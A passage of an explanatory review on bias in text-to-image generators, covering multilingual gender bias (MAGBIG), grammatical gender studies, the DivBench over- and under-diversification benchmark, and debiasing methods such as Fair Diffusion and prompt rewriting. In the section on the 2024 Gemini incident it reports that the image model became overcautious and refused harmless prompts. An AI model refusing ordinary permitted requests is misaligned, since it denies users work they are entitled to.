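Low MAD scores can also be misleading, because MAD is informative about fairness only if the model has understood the prompt. MultiFusion has no official support for Arabic or Japanese, and AltDiffusion has none for German, yet both can produce pictures from prompts in these languages. Their MAD scores were much lower in these languages than in supported ones, but the pictures matched the prompts poorly, and some prompts needed thousands of attempts to yield 100 faces. A model that does not understand the word for "nurse" cannot apply the stereotype of a nurse, so it may show a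 fairly even mixture of people who have nothing to do with nursing.

### Neutral wording and explicit wording

Indirect prompts, which avoid the occupation noun, usually lowered the bias but did not remove it. The reduction was not statistically significant for English (p = 0.055) or Spanish (p = 0.12) in MultiFusion, or for Chinese (p = 0.62) in AltDiffusion.

Removing grammatical gender cannot fully explain the improvement, because AltDiffusion's bias also fell significantly in English, Japanese and Korean, where the direct prompts contained no masculine noun. A description such as "a person who manages finances for others" may evoke a weaker stereotype than "accountant". The model may also process the description less accurately, which would explain part of the apparent gain, as it does the low scores in unsupported languages.

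Pictures from indirect prompts matched the occupation less well. The median number of attempts needed for 100 visible faces rose from 109 to 122 in MultiFusion and from 108 to 114 in AltDiffusion. In the earlier version, Friedrich and colleagues pointed out that the pictures were not necessarily worse. Descriptions of an activity often produced a person at work in a larger scene, whereas direct prompts produced close portraits, a difference that may matter only to people who need a portrait.

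The gender star reduced bias slightly, and the pictures matched the prompt almost as well as they did without it. It could turn a male-appearing lawyer into a female-appearing one but did not reliably do the reverse, and with the star most occupations had a female-appearing majority. The researchers suspect that the encoder splits "Jurist*in" into a masculine stem, a star that was rare in its training data, and a feminine ending, so the model processes the word much like "Juristin", a female lawyer.

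When prompts used explicitly feminine nouns, MultiFusion and AltDiffusion produced almost only female-appearing people in all five languages that have such nouns, even for occupations stereotyped as male. The models can therefore depict a female engineer, but they seldom do so unless the prompt specifies one. Feminine nouns help a user who wants a particular person, but anyone who wants a balanced set still has to choose the gender for each image.

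Fair Diffusion could automate that decision, since it keeps its steering instruction separate from the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues call it substantially more effective than neutral wording, but they give no figures for this comparison in the main text or the appendix. How well it works on multilingual models is therefore still unknown. The model's text encoder still processes the instruction, so results could depend on the instruction's language as well as the prompt's.

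The first version, from January 2024, had a longer title that ended "and Prompt Engineering May Not Help You". The version published in 2025 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, dropped these words but kept the conclusion. Its abstract calls the rewording strategies "largely ineffective", which is harsher than the earlier text's description of indirect descriptions as "one first possible remedy". The word "Magnifies", which stayed in the title, is harder to justify. MAGBIG shows that changing the language can increase bias, but unlike the audit of Stable Diffusion, it doesn't compare the pictures with the training data.

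The Technical University of Munich, where some of the authors work, announced the results in October 2025. In the announcement, *Strength of gender biases in AI images varies across languages*, Rinner (2025) writes that the models amplify gender biases, a claim that goes beyond the evidence for the same reason. Rinner also quotes co-author Alexander Fraser as saying that "language structures have a considerable influence" on bias, but later reports no clear link to grammatical structures. Both statements can be true if grammar changes who appears in individual pictures without consistently changing the average score.

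### Later tests of grammar and language

Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of grammar more directly in *Beyond Content*, and their results support this reading. They collected 200 nouns from French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as the French "une sentinelle", which is feminine but means a guard. They generated 28,800 pictures with DALL-E 3, Flux 1.1 Pro and Ideogram v3, and compared the results with those for English and Chinese translations.

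When prompts used masculine nouns, 73% of the people shown appeared male, compared with 22% for the same concepts in English. The increase was significant in all 15 combinations of language and model. Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect: 38% of people appeared female, an average increase of only 3 percentage points over English. The abstract gives the English figure as 28%, which would make the increase larger, but the detailed results average about 35%. In DALL-E 3, German feminine nouns lowered the share of female-appearing people to 25%, from 53% in English.

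The masculine effect is too large and consistent to dismiss, though some of it may come from translation. For example, the English "gossip" can mean a person who gossips, while the French "commérage" and the German "Tratsch" mean only the talk itself, so these prompts differ in more than grammar. Saeed and colleagues also chose words whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, so the 51-point difference should not be expected for ordinary occupation nouns.

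*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) applied MAGBIG's English and German prompts to five other generators from 2023 and 2024 (DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev) and added prompts for groups of people. The results mostly agree with MAGBIG's. Neutral wording lowered the gender MAD in every model, and English and German did not differ significantly. However, direct German prompts gave more than 80% male-appearing faces in Stable Diffusion 3 and Playground, another sign that the MAD can stay similar while the images shift towards men.

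Klassert and colleagues also report that no model reached the random baseline, but this is doubtful for DALL-E 3. They generated only four pictures per prompt but used MAGBIG's baseline of about 0.08. Four fair coin flips deviate from half by 0.19 on average, because so few flips often split three to one. If they calculated MAD prompt by prompt, DALL-E 3's score of 0.195 is about what an unbiased model would get. Stable Diffusion 3's score of 0.381 is well above that.

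DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English before generating a picture, which may be why its results depended less on the language than those of other models. Of the models Saeed and colleagues tested, it responded least to masculine nouns on average. In *BAFIS*, its share of White faces rose only from 43% in English to 46% in German.

In Stable Diffusion 3, that share rose from 68% to 97%. It also rose in Midjourney, from 70% to 81%, and in FLUX.1-dev, from 87% to 94%, but fell slightly in Playground, from 91% to 88%. The prompts named only occupations and did not mention Germany, so the language alone made the people in most models' pictures more uniformly White.

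## DivBench: testing for too little and too much diversity

Developers who try to counter such uniformity can overcorrect. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users had posted Gemini pictures of the US Founding Fathers as people of colour, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) also lists pictures of a female pope, and of gay couples when users had asked for straight ones.

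A day later, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, which ran on the image generator Imagen 2, to show a range of people for open requests, such as "football players", but had not allowed for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

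*Beyond Overcorrection*, which introduces the Darmstadt group's DivBench test, opens with this incident but gets some of it wrong. Friedrich and colleagues date the pause to 23 February, name Imagen 3 as the model, and say the refusals resulted from Google's attempts to fix the problem. According to Raghavan, the refusals were part of the problem that led to the pause.

Fair Diffusion can make the same kind of mistake. If "firefighter" is in its lookup table, a request for "a male firefighter in Victorian London" still triggers the random draw, which steers half the pictures towards "female person".

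### Sixty prompts and two kinds of error

DivBench, which the group posted in July 2025, measures both under-diversification, which is showing too few kinds of people when the prompt leaves this open, and over-diversification, which is adding kinds of people that the prompt rules out. The benchmark has 60 short entries: 20 leave gender and race open ("CEO", "farmer", "pirate"), 20 fix the gender ("pope", "actress", "Wehrmacht soldier") and 20 fix the race ("Maasai person", "Viking", "samurai").

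Friedrich and colleagues accept three reasons for fixing an attribute. The word may imply it, as "actress" does. An institution may require it, since only baptised men can become pope. Or the group may be well documented and its members may all share the attribute, as with US presidents, none of whom has been a woman. The researchers checked their decisions against Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database of structured facts. For example, they searched Wikidata for the gender of every king of France, and all the results were male.

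Each model generated 100 pictures per entry. LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, labelled the people in them as male or female and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western. The researchers then calculated three scores:

- Precision = correct labels / labels found in the pictures
- Recall = correct labels / labels that the entry allows
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

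Low precision indicates over-diversification, and low recall indicates under-diversification. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The examples in the table follow from these definitions if each label counts once, no matter how many pictures have it.

| Entry and attribute | Labels found | Labels allowed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, gender | male | male, female | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
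| Pope, gender | male, female | male | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| CEO, race | Western | all four | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Maasai person, race | all four | African | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |

F1 therefore penalises an all-male set of CEOs as much as a set of popes that includes women. Weighting the two errors equally is a value judgement, and a company in Google's position might weight them differently.

The paper does not explain how it combines the labels from 100 pictures. If a label counts after appearing in just one picture, a set of 100 CEOs with only one woman gets full recall for gender. The same set is almost as unbalanced as possible under the equal-proportions standard of the group's earlier studies, at 49 percentage points from an even split.

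Counting single appearances would also make the scores very sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose LLaVA mistook 1% of male faces for female. The chance of at least one such error in 100 pictures of male popes is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and one error would halve the precision. The researchers may have required a label to appear in some minimum share of the pictures, which would make the scores more stable. But a model that shows 70% men would still score the same as one that shows 50%, as long as men and women both pass the minimum.

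### Nine models, mostly narrow

The group tested four versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5), two versions of FLUX.1, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 3 and Adobe Firefly. Nearly all had high precision, but recall varied widely. Every model except Firefly showed substantial under-diversification. Firefly had the highest recall and F1 but was also the most prone to over-diversification. DALL-E 3 had the second-highest F1, mainly because of its precision.

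High precision is easier to achieve than it sounds. Every label is correct for an open entry such as "CEO", so precision is always 1. A model that draws nearly everyone as a Western man will also get the pope, the crusader knight and the Wehrmacht soldier right without using any historical information. The test is hard only for models that vary the people they draw, so it exposes Firefly's errors but mostly misses those of the narrower models.

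### Letting a language model decide what to vary

Friedrich and colleagues then tried three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest was a version of Fair Diffusion without the lookup table. It steered every image towards a randomly chosen gender and race, regardless of the prompt.

The other two methods first used Meta's language model Llama 3 to determine which attributes suited the prompt. Llama 3 completed the sentence "The face of a ... is that of a ... person from ... descent", with the benchmark entry in the first gap. It should allow both genders for "CEO" but only one for "pope". Because the answers vary between attempts, the researchers collected several and took a majority vote. "Context-aware Fair Diffusion" used the result to steer only the attributes that Llama 3 had left open. The last method, prompt rewriting, added the chosen attributes to the prompt instead of steering.

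Prompt rewriting scored best on all three measures. Its precision was even higher than the unmodified model's, probably because rewriting makes explicit what a word like "pope" only implies. The researchers noticed that models generally did better with explicit terms such as "firewoman", which fits their finding that feminine nouns work reliably while neutral wording has a weak effect. Context-aware Fair Diffusion came second on precision and F1, and third on recall, behind Firefly. Random steering also raised recall above the unmodified model's, but it lost precision because it changed people's attributes even when the prompt had specified them.

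The group's own steering method did worse than prompt rewriting, the approach that its 2023 preprint had argued against. A language model now supplies the understanding of language that rewriting needs. The preprint's concern about changes to the rest of the picture still stands, because DivBench doesn't measure whether the composition is preserved. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to change only the person in a picture they like, though hardly at all to someone who wants 100 varied CEOs.

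The comparison may also depend on how strongly the researchers steered the model. They report no settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and other teams' tests of Fair Diffusion gave very different results between models. Either way, rewriting has the practical advantage of working on commercial services that give users no access to the generation steps.

*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) also uses a language model to find the attributes to vary. Llama 3 was used to identify which genders and origins fit the prompt, whereas the language model in FairT2I lists sensitive attributes that are likely to appear in the pictures, and these need not be gender or race. The system then draws a value at random and adds it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

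The probability of drawing the value z for the prompt y is:

p(z | y) = exp(s(y, z) / T) / Σ exp(s(y, z′) / T)

The sum runs over all possible values z′. The score s measures how strongly a value goes with the prompt, and the temperature T controls how much that score counts. One option is to set s to the logarithm of a group's share in employment statistics. If 10% of the people in an occupation are women and 90% are men, T = 1 reproduces those shares, T = 2 raises the women's share to 25%, and a very high T brings it close to 50%. A provider could therefore choose a point between the existing workforce and equal shares. Sakurai and Sato equate the equal-shares case with Fair Diffusion. The target is the same in Fair Diffusion's main experiments, but FairT2I reaches it by changing the prompt.

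FairT2I has no separate step that checks whether a value suits the context. One of its example prompts is "a knight holding a long sword". A female knight would be a welcome variation in a fantasy picture but an error in a picture of the Crusades, and the prompt does not specify which picture the user wants.

Developers can also train the generator to vary the people it depicts instead of changing each prompt. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives an example with FLUX.1-dev. Before the training, FairFace labelled 12 of the model's 16 pictures of a bookkeeper as White and four as Latino. After the training, it labelled seven of 16 as White, three as Asian, three as Latino, two as Black and one as Indian.

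The paper also tests whether a model trained for diversity starts adding people to pictures when the prompt doesn't ask for any. On 80 prompts for subjects such as objects and landscapes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 put a person in 2.2% of pictures before the new training and 1.6% after it.

### How far to trust a 60-entry test

DivBench is small because, Friedrich and colleagues say, they preferred careful annotation to a larger data set. But in a group of 20 entries, one entry whose precision drops from 1 to 0.5 lowers the group's average by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Wan, Wu and colleagues, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built a benchmark of 756 fact-checked cases to measure how often prompts that ask for diversity make historical pictures inaccurate.

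Some of the entries are also open to dispute. "Sumo wrestler" leaves gender and race open, although professional sumo admits only men, and a similar institutional rule is the reason the pope's gender is fixed. "Olympic medal winner" has a fixed race, although medallists come from every continent. A picture of a female US president counts as an error even if the user is illustrating a novel. The researchers acknowledge that many other definitions are possible.

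None of the four racial categories clearly fits a sheikha or a desert nomad, though both entries are supposed to test race. The 60 entries also don't include any that combine a present-day job with a stated race, such as Raghavan's example of "a white veterinarian with a dog", even though users had complained that Gemini would not show White people on request.

The researchers concede that LLaVA has its own biases. It processes the whole image, so it could classify a woman in papal robes as a man because of the robes, which would make precision look better than it is. Automatic scores may also differ from what people notice. Klassert and colleagues collected users' judgements alongside the usual bias metrics and found that the two only partly agreed.

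When Llama 3, instead of the user, determines which people suit a prompt, its stereotypes could exclude people who belong there. DivBench would detect this for its 20 open entries, but users write many other prompts, so even a larger benchmark wouldn't solve the problem.

### Image generators in late 2025 and 2026

The models in DivBench date from 2022 to 2024. For newer ones, the most direct evidence comes from *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in late January 2026. Each model generated 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four prompts that did not describe the person. The table shows the percentage that the classifier DeepFace labelled as women.

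| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| a person | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| an individual | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| someone | 99.5 | 72.5 |
| All four | 93.7 | 29.4 |

The two models lean in opposite directions. GPT Image 1.5 generates almost all men when the prompt says "a human being", but mostly women when it says "someone". Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected an earlier male skew, but this is a guess.

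These numbers also show how easy DivBench's recall could be to satisfy. "Human" is one of its open entries, and if a single appearance were enough, GPT Image 1.5 would get full recall for gender with about three women in 400 pictures of "a human being".

DeepFace classified 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's as White. Two years earlier, Google had apologised for showing too wide a range of people. Balestri used the companies' programming interfaces, however, and a chatbot that adds its own instructions to a prompt could produce different results.

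His measurements of skin colour make the Gemini result look a little less uniform. On a scale of six skin types from lightest to darkest, 71% of Gemini's pictures for "a person" fell into the third or fourth type, while 94% of GPT's fell into the two lightest. Make-up may have darkened the measured colour, since both models often showed women wearing blush.

The problem shows little sign of having lessened as models improved. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion, from 1.5 to 3 Medium, using 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations. On average, women's share of the pictures was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. Between 82% and 99% of the pictures of scientists showed men, although women make up 48% of US scientists, which makes the labour-market standard almost the same as equal shares. A small comparison on five occupations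 suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was slightly less biased.

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, where they conclude that general-purpose models are becoming less biased. But their result doesn't apply to the people in pictures, because they asked for pictures of 100 random objects and measured, for example, whether a model added things the prompt had not mentioned.

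*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports familiar stereotypes in more recent generators, based on only ten pictures per occupation from each generator. In the examples from HiDream-I1-Dev, doctors and athletes are mostly men, nurses and fashion models are mostly women, and most people have light skin.

DivBench would not detect a generator that includes every group but portrays them unequally. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2, for people of stated origin, sex and occupation. They scored the faces with software trained to predict how attractive each would look to people. In every generator, faces from prompts for White people scored higher on both main measures than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people.

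The software might favour White faces, so the team also applied it to photographs of real people. The gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations on one measure and 0.38 on the other in the photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures. The scores agree only moderately with human ratings, so they are better evidence of a difference in how the generators depict the two groups than of how large that difference looks to a viewer.
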